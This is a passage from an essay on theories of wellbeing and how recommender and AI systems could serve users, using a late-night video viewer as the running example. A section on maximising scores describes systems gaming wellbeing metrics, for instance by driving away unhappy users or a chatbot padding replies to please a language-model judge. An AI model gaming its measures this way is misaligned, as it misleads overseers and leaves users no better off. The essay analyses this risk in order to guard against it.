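In reply, Norlin suggests weakening the requirement so that "full information" means everything the person is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate, points out that Sobel's argument needs an adviser who never makes mistakes. It reports Stephen Campbell's proposal that the adviser could compare lives two at a time and produce a rough ranking, much as people rank flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa goes further and doubts that knowing what a life feels like adds anything important to knowing the facts about it.

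The essay on ideal advisers offers a different reply, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system could simulate several versions of a person who had developed in different ways, then have them vote and trade like members of a parliament, so that no single mind has to take in every life. But the result can depend on the voting rule. Suppose three versions of the late-night viewer prefer an early night by 1 unit each, and two prefer the series by 2 units each. A majority vote favours the early night by 3 to 2, while adding up the strengths of preference favours the series by 4 to 3. Adding up strengths also assumes that a unit means the same for every version.

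Sobel and Rosati's argument is strongest where the options would make someone into very different people, as with joining a religious order. It matters much less for Lonnie, or for a viewer choosing between seven hours' sleep and five, because an adviser would only have to compare similar lives. The viewer has also already experienced days after both amounts of sleep.

### How the facts are presented

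Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, argued that the outcome of Brandt's procedure depends on how the person represents the facts. For example, a smoker can learn about lung cancer from a percentage, a photograph or a conversation with a dying man. If the photograph removes the desire to smoke and the percentage doesn't, full information doesn't determine whether the desire is rational.

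The order in which someone learns the facts may matter too. A person who hears about the pleasures of a career before its costs may end up with different desires from someone who hears about the costs first. Railton hoped that a series of small corrections to a person's beliefs, whatever their order, would lead to the same desires, but called this "a big 'if'".

Sobel's account of why information matters narrows the acceptable ways to present it. He thinks information should give people an accurate idea of what an option would be like, so even a vivid description is bad if it makes a rare complication look typical. This standard works for a hangover or a tired morning. It helps less with a one-in-ten chance of an illness in forty years, because no experience corresponds to a tenth of an illness. A system could try several fair presentations and act only when they all led to the same desire.

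### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a further difficulty in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about most. Having a child may do both. Paul's imaginary example is becoming a vampire. Your friends who have tried it all say it is wonderful and that you can't understand it until you do it too. But they are judging it by a vampire's values, and you don't know what being a vampire is like.

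An adviser faces the same problem. An adviser who hasn't had the experience lacks information, but having it may change their values so that they no longer share the actual person's. A heroin user might be enthusiastic because they have discovered something good, or merely because of the drug's effects. The pineapple case seems easy because the taster's other values don't change.

Statistics about similar people can help with part of this. They might show that most parents are glad they had children, or that most people who try a drug later wish they hadn't. But they can't settle whether satisfaction counts in an experience's favour when the experience also changed the person's standard of satisfaction. Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences partly to discover who they will become. Yudkowsky responds to the heroin case by relying on a person's present values, including the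 value they place on satisfying desires they don't yet have. That would rule out the drug, but it might also rule out demanding music and unfamiliar friendships if the person can see their value only afterwards.

### Why the informed self should have authority

Even an adviser who overcame all these difficulties might not be worth obeying. David Enoch argued in 2005 that desire theorists have no good reason to appeal to idealised desires instead of actual ones. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it more accurately. But if things are good for a person because they desire them, there seems to be no independent fact for idealised desires to track more accurately.

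Sobel replies that an uninformed desire is often for something other than the option as it really is. A person who wants a job they have imagined wrongly doesn't, in an important sense, want that job. Correcting their idea of the job respects their desires and requires no independent standard of what is good for them. The argument is convincing for mistakes about what an option is like, but it gives less support to the other changes on Yudkowsky's list, such as becoming more like the person one wishes to be.

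Shemmer asks what would make the adviser give good advice, since being informed and rational doesn't make someone kind. An adviser with tastes of his own might want the actual person to work hard so that he could watch them suffer. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent assumes an account of wellbeing, because benevolence means promoting someone's wellbeing. At a minimum, Shemmer requires that somebody the actual person has reason to trust could see why the advice made sense.

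That requirement is also good practice for a system. Yudkowsky says that someone helping another person should not extrapolate beyond what that person would readily agree with, and should defer if the person says they have heard the argument and still disagree. He thinks different precautions apply to extremely powerful machines, but a video app is closer to the human case. It could tell a viewer how the last ten late nights had affected their sleep, and leave the decision to them.

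### Inferring preferences with corrected beliefs

Engineers can build a modest version of informed preference without simulating a better-informed self. They estimate separately what someone values and what they believe, replace the false beliefs with accurate ones, and recalculate the expected utility of each option.

Suppose a viewer values another episode at 3 units and a bad morning at −10, and thinks the episode raises the chance of a bad morning by 10 percentage points. The net value of watching is then 3 − 0.1 × 10 = +2. If the real figure is 60 points, the corrected value is 3 − 0.6 × 10 = −3, so an informed version of the viewer would stop. A second viewer might know the real figure but mind bad mornings much less, valuing one at about −1.7. Their net value is also about +2, but their beliefs need no correction. Both viewers choose to watch, so to tell them apart the app would have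 to ask how likely they think a bad morning is.

In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine developed a method for helping people who misunderstand how their actions affect the world. Their program used people's errors on tasks with known goals to infer how they thought the controls behaved. It could then infer what they were trying to do on a new task and adjust the controls to help. They tested it in simulations and with 12 people, who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. The method relies on practice tasks with known goals, which nobody can supply for a whole life or even for an evening's viewing.

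Other programs treat people as limited reasoners. In 2020, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled a person as someone who plans a little way ahead, acts, then plans again, so their program could infer goals even from plans that failed. An engineer could rerun such a model with more planning. Suppose one episode is worth +2 but ends on a cliffhanger that will lead the viewer to watch a second one worth −5. The viewer values starting at +2 when looking one step ahead, but at −3 when looking two steps ahead. Extra planning corrects their choice without changing their values, but it would not generate new arguments or lead them to question what they care about.

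### Having a language model do the reflecting

A language model can produce arguments and reconsider them, so a designer could use one to predict what a user would conclude if better informed. The designer would give the model an interview with the user, a record of their choices, the facts, and the best arguments on each side. Repeating this with the facts in different orders would measure Yudkowsky's spread. If 19 of 20 runs favoured an earlier bedtime, the answer would be much more stable than if 11 did.

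A stable answer can still be inaccurate. The model might favour early nights whoever the user is, because its training data are full of advice about sleep. The designer could check by running the same procedure on other people's records. If the answer was always the same, the designer would learn little from it about this user.

Researchers have tested the simpler task of predicting the answers people actually give. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In a 2025 project by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated twins averaged only about 0.2 across 19 studies (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). A simulation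 can get many answers right by giving the most common answer, but this correlation depends on detecting how one person differs from another, which is also necessary for predicting a person's informed preferences.

Both projects compared simulations with answers people gave without weeks of reflection. A better test would have a model predict what each participant will conclude after two weeks of reading and discussion, and then have the participants do both. Even a perfect score would confirm only the predictions for those two weeks. Nobody can check a prediction about someone with unlimited knowledge, and the further a simulation goes beyond what real people can do, the more its designer has to accept without testing.

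### What the designer still has to decide

A team building such a system for the late-night viewer would have to choose which version of the viewer to start from. The viewer may reach different conclusions from the same facts at one in the morning and at breakfast, and any formal objective that favours one version over the other needs further justification. The team would also have to decide which facts are relevant. Sleep research clearly is, but it is less obvious whether to include the fact that friends will be discussing the series tomorrow, or how the viewer will feel about this year when they are old.

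The simulation also has no natural stopping point. After a week of simulated thought, a viewer might want an earlier bedtime, and after ten years they might want to give up television. One option, based on Yudkowsky's measure of distance, is to stop while the actual viewer could still follow the explanation and agree with it. A system that stopped there would correct the belief that five hours' sleep is enough. It would be less useful to a viewer who accepted every fact and kept watching anyway, unless they had agreed beforehand that their adviser could turn off the next episode.

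## The view that wellbeing is something other than satisfied preference

On the fifth view, preferences are at most evidence of what is good for someone. A viewer could know exactly what late nights do to them, approve of the habit, and still be worse off because of it. This is hard to explain if a person's good depends on their preferences, however well informed. On this view, a system should look at how the person's life is going, including how they feel, how well they sleep and whether they see their friends, and try to improve it.

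### The case for pleasure

Hedonists hold that the value of a pleasure or a pain depends on how strong it is and how long it lasts. Pleasure in this sense includes contentment and absorption as well as thrills. In their view, friendship and success benefit people only by improving their experiences. The theory deals easily with Parfit's addict, because it counts injections that feel neither good nor bad as worth nothing.

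In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out that hedonists have to accept that the machine would make your life go better. Most people dislike the idea, mainly because they want to do things, not merely experience doing them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes studies in which 84% of participants were averse to plugging in when they read Nozick's version, and 71% when they read a shorter one.

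Hedonists reply that people may refuse to plug in for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists several that hedonists have suggested. People may doubt that the machine would work, feel responsible for the family they would leave behind, find the tank horrifying, or prefer whatever life they already have.

Felipe De Brigard tested this last explanation in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine that their lives so far had taken place inside a machine and that they could now choose to be unplugged. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half chose to stay. Anyone who put reality first should have left in both cases. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) again uses the reversed story to argue that status quo bias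 affects these decisions.

Each version had only 24 readers, but Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, reached a similar conclusion. He asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in an experience machine, and a slight majority picked the machine over reality. Weijers concludes that this fairer scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories, such as hedonism, on which only mental states matter.

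### Wanting more without enjoying more

For addiction, the most useful part of hedonism is its distinction between wanting something and enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that these depend on partly separate processes in the brain. They measure enjoyment in animals by facial expression, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes evidence against the view, once held by many scientists, that the brain chemical dopamine produces pleasure. Rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant areas still licked their lips normally when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, but they never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord.

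*Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes the opposite experiment. Nerve cells release dopamine into the gaps between them, and a protein clears it away. The researchers used mutant mice with a tenth of the normal amount of this protein, which left 70% more dopamine in the gaps. They trained these mice and ordinary ones to run along a runway for a sweet reward. The mutants learned in fewer trials, left the start box sooner, paused less, resisted distractions better and took a straighter path. But when the researchers gave them sugar and watched their faces, the mutants showed no more enjoyment than the ordinary mice.

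Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people react more strongly to cues, and that this can last for years after they stop. On their account, these people come to want the drug more without liking it more. Some of the best evidence in people comes from treatments for Parkinson's disease that act directly on dopamine receptors. Up to 45% of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble or shop. Some patients also crave far more of their dopamine medication than their doctors prescribe, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do.

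Addicts may still get pleasure from the drug they crave. Robinson and Berridge say there is little evidence that liking usually declines. Psychiatric News (2021) reports on a study that tested drinkers repeatedly over ten years. Among the 39 who had an alcohol use disorder at the end, the desire for more alcohol after a drink had increased at both the five-year and ten-year tests, while liking had stayed high and stable. *Subjective Responses to Alcohol* reports that the people who liked alcohol most at the outset were also among the most likely to develop a disorder. Pleasure may therefore help explain how the habit starts.

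Something similar may happen with screens. File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, surveyed 749 adults about four kinds of drug and ten activities, including social media and watching series. Participants imagined doing whatever they thought they had overdone in the past year, then rated how good it would feel (liking) and how much willpower it would take to resist (wanting). Wanting was higher in people with more frequent and severe problems, but liking was not. This is weaker evidence than the alcohol study, because the survey did not follow participants over time, and people who say they overdo something would naturally also say it is hard to resist.

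A system that learns from choices will wrongly infer that something benefits a person more when the person only wants it more. Suppose a viewer continues to another episode on 50% of evenings in January and 90% in June, but rates the episodes 6 out of 10 for enjoyment in both months. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the inferred value of continuing relative to stopping rises by 2.2 units. A hedonist would conclude that each episode does the viewer as much good as before. If the viewer enjoys every episode, the extra ones still improve their life unless they displace something the viewer would have enjoyed more.

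### Goods that people need not want

The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him. In fact his wife was unfaithful and his colleagues only pretended to respect him. Hedonists have to regard his life as no worse than that of a man with the same experiences whose family really loved him. Desire theorists can disagree, since the businessman wanted to be loved and wasn't. But the Happier Lives Institute describes a general objection to desire theories, which is that people want friendship because it is valuable, not the other way round. Objective-list theorists avoid both problems by counting friendship as good in itself, usually alongside success, knowledge, virtuous behaviour and health.

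Amartya Sen, the economist who doubted that actions alone reveal preferences, also argued that we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could have a meal. Martha Nussbaum developed the idea into a list of ten capabilities that every society should guarantee up to some minimum, though people need not use them all. Her list includes bodily health, imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason and play. Sen declined to endorse a fixed list and preferred to leave its contents to public discussion. Both were writing mainly about what societies owe people, but the idea also applies to a video app, whose designers could ask whether a viewer is able to stop at eleven, regardless of when they actually stop.

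Sen's strongest argument against relying on preferences or contentment is that people adapt to deprivation. He cites a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers near Calcutta described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows in India tended to be especially deprived of food and medical care. People who see no prospect of a better life may stop wanting one. Similarly, if someone lonely has stopped looking at local events because nobody ever goes with them, a recommender will model them as uninterested in events.

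Outsiders can also see adaptation where there is none. The philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women in Delhi who wore the veil and lived in partial seclusion. They knew that the practice was uncomfortable and limited their movements, and also that it gave them standing. Someone who assumed that they had merely got used to it would have missed their reasons. A system that knew only that a person's preferences were unusual, or that they suited somebody else, would lack good grounds for dismissing them.

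The main objection to objective lists is that something can hardly be good for a person if it doesn't appeal to them at all. Suppose the list includes understanding classical music, and a man goes to many concerts and comes to understand the music very well, but he doesn't enjoy it, doesn't want it and never sees the point. It is hard to believe that his life has gone better. Peter Railton, who proposed the ideal adviser, thought that whatever is good for a person must be able to engage them in some way, at least if they were rational and aware.

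Hybrid theories are meant to answer this objection. Parfit suggested that hedonists and list theorists might each have half the truth, and that it is best for people to be engaged in worthwhile things that they strongly want to be engaged in. One simple version multiplies how much a person enjoys something by how worthwhile it is. If the concerts have a worth of 8 and the man's enjoyment is 0, they do him no good. If his enjoyment rises to 5, they add 40 to his wellbeing, while a quiz show with an enjoyment of 5 and a worth of 1 adds 5.

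Multiplying enjoyment by the worth of its object is too strict in some cases. It implies that a silly game with a worth of 0 would do a tired person no good, however much they laughed. Pain needs separate treatment, because a headache is bad for someone whether or not it is connected to anything else of importance. A more plausible hybrid theory gives enjoyment some value by itself and extra value when its object is worthwhile. It also gives recommenders a sensible rule, which is to look for worthwhile things that the person would enjoy.

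### Three ways to measure wellbeing

The most common method is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked 229 women such questions twice, two weeks apart, and found a correlation of 0.59 between the answers. So about 40% of the variation between people's scores comes from things that can change within two weeks, such as mood or how someone happens to read the scale.

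Suppose satisfaction scores vary between people with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and a change to a feed raises them by 0.1. One person's score will typically differ from the average by about 1.3 points, so the benefit would be too small to see in any individual's answers. A platform that compared two groups would need about 6,300 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Large platforms can easily include that many, but the average effect wouldn't tell them whether the change suited a particular viewer.

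Life-satisfaction questions also fit the fifth view less well than they appear to. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that theories equating wellbeing with life satisfaction are really desire theories that count only global desires, like Parfit's global preferences. If so, a system that maximised satisfaction scores would still serve preferences, including those that had adapted to deprivation.

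Hedonists have more use for repeated sampling of mood. A phone prompts people several times a day to say how they feel at that moment, so they don't have to remember or sum up. A single rating is a poor guide to someone's week, but random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings. If each rating differs from the weekly average by about 2 points, the mean of 35 ratings will be off by only about 0.3, provided the errors are independent. Often they aren't, because people ignore prompts when they are deep in conversation or too miserable to respond, and a prompt during a good film reduces the enjoyment it is meant to measure. File and colleagues also cite Robinson and Berridge, who think people may be unable to tell wanting from liking in their own experience. For example, someone gripped by a series may report enjoying it when they only want to keep watching.

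Flourishing scales, which ask about several parts of life, fit objective lists best. One that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed in 2017 has twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Combining many answers reduces random error, but not errors that affect all the answers, such as a habit of choosing high numbers. The seven-part scale that File and colleagues used had an internal consistency of 0.82, where 1 would mean that the items agreed perfectly. This shows that people's answers are correlated, but not that they are accurate. The answers are also self-reports, and Sen's widows would probably have rated their health highly. Step counts and sleep records would be closer to what list theorists care about, but there is no comparable device for measuring friendship.

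The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* recommends using imperfect measures of wellbeing, arguing that people have always pursued good lives without agreeing on a definition. It notes that any single app captures only a small part of a user's life, and that the app's effect on the rest is hard to isolate. It suggests that language models could help by interviewing users about how a product affects them.

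### Positive alignment

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend or value, and has mostly concentrated on preventing harm. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026) compares this to psychology's focus on illness before the field also began to study happiness and strengths. Its sixteen authors include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity. The paper defines positive alignment as developing AI systems that stay safe and cooperative and actively support human and ecological flourishing. It says this support should be pluralistic, sensitive to context, "user-authored" (directed by the users themselves) and "polycentric" (with oversight shared among many institutions).

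They sort theories of wellbeing into four families, adding theories of virtue and human excellence to the usual three, and decline to choose between them. Their technical suggestions cover every stage of development:

- **Data.** Developers would add more examples of helpful conversation and of ethical thinking from different cultures, and write artificial examples where real ones are scarce. At present they mostly filter out harmful text.
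- **Training.** Reward models would score traits such as honesty and helpfulness separately. Conversations that continue over long periods would teach a model when to disagree, when to defer and when to resist a passing wish that conflicts with the user's stated long-term goals.
- **Memory.** An assistant would keep a record of the user's goals and give reflective values priority over impulsive requests.
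- **Evaluation.** Researchers would follow users over time to see whether they became more capable and less lonely, or merely dependent. As an early sign, they could check whether someone who had completed a task with help could later do it alone.

The paper reports no experiment on any of these. Some, including the treatment of memory, are closer to serving what people endorse on reflection than to serving an independent standard of wellbeing.

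Laukkonen and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by asking who sets the goals. They call it consented guidance when users authorise a system to hold them to their own higher aims, and technocratic imposition when a company defines and enforces those aims. Under their proposal, users could have a system that simply follows instructions or choose from a market of value packages, such as one for homeschooling from an educational charity.

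This largely answers the charge for a user who wants help, but the outcome still depends on preferences. The lonely person who has stopped wanting company is unlikely to choose a package that encourages it. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge this gap but leave open what should happen when a system's assessment of someone's long-term flourishing contradicts what that person wants. If the system always defers to the user, it can aim at flourishing only for people who already want it to, but overriding the user means acting on someone else's idea of a good life.

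### Benchmarks for flourishing

Developers can test how well chatbots' answers promote flourishing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which covers character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. A chatbot answers questions one at a time, and other language models, each playing a specialist in one of the seven areas, grade the answers against written criteria.

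The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores together and takes the seventh root. A chatbot that scored 90 in six areas and 30 in the other would have an ordinary average of 81 but a geometric mean of 77, because high scores compensate less for a low one in a geometric mean. The benchmark's threshold for strong alignment is 90, and no model reached it in all seven areas.

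*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) reports that the 28 models in the earlier tests scored from the high 40s to the high 80s, and did better on finances and health than on faith, relationships and purpose. The paper interprets this as a weakness in subjects that depend on values, and adds a version of the benchmark that grades answers from a Christian perspective. A secular humanist might draw up a third version and rank the same models differently. Objective-list theorists have always had to defend what is on their lists, and in a benchmark each disputed item affects the score.

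The grades also assess only the text of an answer, not its effect on the reader's life. A warm, sensible answer about loneliness could score highly whether the reader then phoned a friend or came back to the chatbot every night. Laukkonen and colleagues criticise tests based on single answers for the same reason, and want studies that follow people over time.

### What happens when a system maximises the score

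A measure that works well for monitoring a system can fail once the system is trained to increase it. Suppose 80 users of an app rate their lives 7 out of 10 and 20 rate theirs 3, for an average of 6.2. If an update drives the 20 unhappy users away, the average rises to 7 without anyone's life improving. The platform could avoid this mistake by continuing to survey people who leave.

Other shortcuts are harder to block and depend on the measure. A system could raise life satisfaction by lowering people's expectations, producing the adaptation that worried Sen. It could raise sampled mood by distracting people from a problem they needed to deal with. A chatbot trained to score well with a language model as judge could learn to mention family and purpose in every reply. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that optimising a single proxy such as happiness may distort the flourishing it stands for,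 since good lives can include struggle and sometimes suffering.

Facebook's 2018 ranking change illustrates the risk of using proxies for wellbeing. The company began to favour "meaningful social interactions", partly because research had linked these to wellbeing, and measured them largely by comments, reactions and reshares. Documents leaked in 2021 showed that its own researchers thought the change had rewarded outrage, because angry posts also attract comments.

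Developers can reduce these risks by training on several measures and checking the results against others withheld from the system. If mood scores rise while sleep, friendships and the reports of former users stay the same or get worse, the gain is probably not real. A wellbeing score may be safest when used to choose between a few designs that people have already examined, because the system then has much less opportunity to find shortcuts than it would over millions of small adjustments.

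### The late-night viewer's next day

A hedonist would judge the late-night viewer's choice by comparing the enjoyment gained with the enjoyment lost. Suppose two extra hours of a series each feel 3 points better than neutral, a gain of 6, and the sleep they replace counts as zero. If each of the next day's fourteen waking hours feels half a point worse, the loss is 7 and staying up was a small mistake. For someone who needs less sleep and loses only 0.2 points an hour, the loss is 2.8 and staying up was worth it.

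The app could estimate the difference by turning automatic play on and off on random nights, with the viewer's agreement, and asking about their mood the next day. If mood varies by 1.5 points from day to day for other reasons, an effect of half a point would be clear only after about 72 nights with automatic play and 72 without, or nearly five months. Using data from similar viewers would shorten the wait but make the estimate less specific to this viewer.

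A list theorist would also consider the viewer's health and whether they watch alone or with a partner they otherwise hardly see. Neither theory requires the viewer to have an opinion about the evening, so both can be applied to someone who watches without thinking about it. An evening that cheered a viewer up might also have been good for them even if they feel guilty about it.

The willing addict is the hardest case. The system might find that the habit was damaging the addict's health and making most of their days worse, and it could show them the evidence and offer a limit. If they refused the limit, a system that followed Laukkonen and colleagues' idea of consented guidance would have to keep recommending episodes. To override them, it would have to rely on a theory of wellbeing that they reject and on measurements that could be wrong about them.

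## The view that a system should not aim at a person's good

The sixth view is that a recommender should leave the willing addict alone, because deciding what is good for people is not its job. Some defenders of this view, mainly economists, think systems and policies should give people options and let them choose. Others, mainly AI researchers, think a system should follow the standards of its role, as a good librarian or assistant does, without relying on a theory of what makes the user's life go well.

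### The rational agent inside the person

When people choose inconsistently, behavioural economists usually treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Programs that infer preferences and mistakes together take a similar approach.

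Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that preference purification treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. They begin with cases where people are clearly inconsistent but it is unclear which choice is wrong. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug, and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Being told that a mug is yours is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier.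 Hunger explains the difference, but it doesn't show that the healthy snack is the right choice.

Thaler and Sunstein's own example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. They conclude that the director should arrange the food to make customers better off, as judged by the customers themselves. Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always such a judgement to find. Their imaginary customer, Joe, takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. Their argument has four steps:

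1. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake.
2. These facts may not add up to a ranking, because there may be no correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment.
3. If they don't, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking it.
4. His choice can therefore depend on the display too, so it cannot tell the director which display suits Joe's true preferences.

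If a rational person must be able to rank any two options, SuperReasoner would have to settle on a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily. That would give us no reason to think Joe had implicitly held the same ranking all along.

The same doubt applies to the viewer who usually watched a second episode when it played automatically but seldom did when they had to press a button. Discounting the nights when it played automatically assumes that the viewer's choices on the other nights show what they really want. A critic could reply that having to press a button is a nuisance that puts people off something they enjoy.

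Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as when a household picks a more expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, since households don't want to pay more for identical energy. Infante and colleagues also accept that dividing a person into two systems may be a reasonable way to describe drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Their critique is therefore strongest for everyday inconsistencies, such as wanting documentaries at three and comedies at nine, and weakest for addiction.

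Sugden applies this view even to financial confusion. In one experiment, people valued the same investment twice, once from its final payout and once from its rate of return. When people who misunderstood compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the payout-based value as correct. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden objects that payouts and rates are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. His objection is hard to accept in the case of a saver who doesn't realise that $100 at 5% a year grows to about $432 in 30 years. That saver is missing a fact about what they are buying, and an adviser can supply it without any theory of an inner self.

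*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the correction of preferences in a different way. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which is about how people reason, from structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. Economists could then describe correction as making a person's preferences fit together, without supposing that the person has a flawless reasoner hidden inside. But people can usually reconcile two conflicting choices in more than one way. A video app could not decide from coherence alone whether to drop the plan a user made in the afternoon or what the user wants at midnight.

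Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for these methods. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to build a consistent picture from the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey, and can do so without claiming to have found the patient's true preferences. Engineers could treat scores for enrichment and temptation as similar simplifications to help them make decisions, but they would then have to stop claiming that their system only uncovers what users really want.

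### Judging a system by the options it gives

Sugden instead judges arrangements by the opportunities they give people. Under his opportunity criterion, which he defends in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, it is in a person's interest to be able to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on when they make a choice. Those preferences need not be consistent from one day to the next.

Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at the age of 30. You can know that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether at 75 you will want to spend it on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs. A financial adviser who recommends the larger pension isn't judging what matters in your life. Similarly, Sugden advises citizens to ask markets and governments for opportunities, and leaves each citizen to decide how to use them.

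Sugden (2018), in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, imagines planning to spend Saturday on chores, then seeing the sunshine and going to the seaside for crab sandwiches instead. The café owner has read the weather forecast and bought extra crab for customers who didn't yet know they were coming. Thaler and Sunstein disapprove of a similar business at O'Hare Airport, where the smell of cinnamon buns draws travellers away from a stand selling fruit and yoghurt. Both sellers serve what people want when they buy, even if they had planned otherwise.

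Sugden thinks people have reason to value such sellers. People can regard whatever they come to want as their own preference, even if they cannot predict it and would not choose it now. He calls someone with this attitude a responsible agent.

With Ben McQuillin, he modelled a market that serves people in this way. Everyone starts with one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for all other goods, and uses them up over two periods. In the first period, people give money a weight of 0.75 and wine a weight of 0.25, and they plan as if these weights will not change. In the second period, the weights reverse. The table compares a market with no traders to one with traders who foresee the change.

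| | Without traders | With traders |
|---|---|---|
| Price of wine in the first period | 1/3 | 1 |
| Price of wine in the second period | 3 | 1 |
| First-period consumption | 0.5 money, 0.5 wine | 0.75 money, 0.25 wine |
| Second-period consumption | 0.5 money, 0.5 wine | 0.25 money, 0.75 wine |

Without traders, everyone wants to make the same trades at the same time, so nobody can make them. Traders buy half a unit of wine from each person in the first period and sell it back in the second, and competition between them keeps the price constant. People then consume more of what they want in each period. Sugden and McQuillin prove that, in competitive markets of this kind, people collectively have every opportunity for voluntary exchange that they want to use.

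However, the traders make people worse off by the standards of the original plan. The model measures utility as a weighted sum of the logarithms of the amounts consumed. On that measure, the first-period self would value the outcome with traders the same as having 0.43 units of each good in each period, compared with 0.5 without them. If the wine were late-night episodes and the trader a video app, the result would be a success by the opportunity criterion even though the planning self would call it a failure.

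### The person who asks to be bound

People who want fewer options are the hard case for this criterion. In Sugden's formal work, the opportunity to restrict your own later opportunities has zero value.

A viewer with present bias might pay to lock the app in the afternoon and pay to unlock it at eleven that night. Sugden points out that a competitive market tends to supply both services. The lock may therefore work only if a rule stops people from selling a way to unlock it. British regulation has such a rule for online gambling. People can use a service called Gamstop to exclude themselves for at least six months. They cannot cancel early, and licensed companies have to turn them away.

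In *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), to which Sugden replied under the same title, Schubert objects that the responsible agent would reject any kind of self-constraint and is therefore an unconvincing role model. Sugden accepts that some people would choose to have others enforce a limit, for example against passing urges for harmful and addictive products, and he doesn't call them irresponsible. But he considers such cases exceptional and thinks the criterion represents most people's interests well enough most of the time. In his later response to critics, he conceded that in his 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*, he was perhaps too casual in doubting how often people recognise self-control problems in themselves.

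Dold and Rizzo, in *Taking psychology seriously*, call the opportunity criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. They argue that people also care about agency, a sense of competence and control. Sugden adapts one of their examples, in which a hypermarket opens in a small town and each resident might wish to stay away but be unable to resist its low prices and wide range. This is a problem for Sugden because he defines autonomy as a person's sense of being in control of their actions, and rejects the idea that it requires the approval of higher-order desires. Addicts who feel they have lost control lack autonomy even on his definition.

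Sugden's other commitments give a better reason to respect a request for a lock. He opposes policies that correct errors people don't recognise in themselves, such as fuel-economy rules that assume car buyers give too little thought to running costs. But he thinks consumers who admit to skipping the small print in insurance contracts could reasonably approve of a regulator that makes companies highlight the most important clauses. A viewer who asks for a lock has made a similar admission.

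The charge of paternalism is also weak here. In Sugden's account, the core cases of paternalism involve someone acting as a guardian uninvited, but an app that enforces a limit at the user's request has been invited. The user may want to withdraw the request at midnight, but they made it because they expected to feel that way.

A video app can lock people out from eleven at night until six in the morning without removing much opportunity, if they can cancel the lock during the day. The lock would still frustrate someone who decides at eleven that tonight's series is worth a bad morning. A short delay would suit that person better, and the app could offer a firm lock to people who keep waiting out the delay and regretting it.

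### Norms for a role

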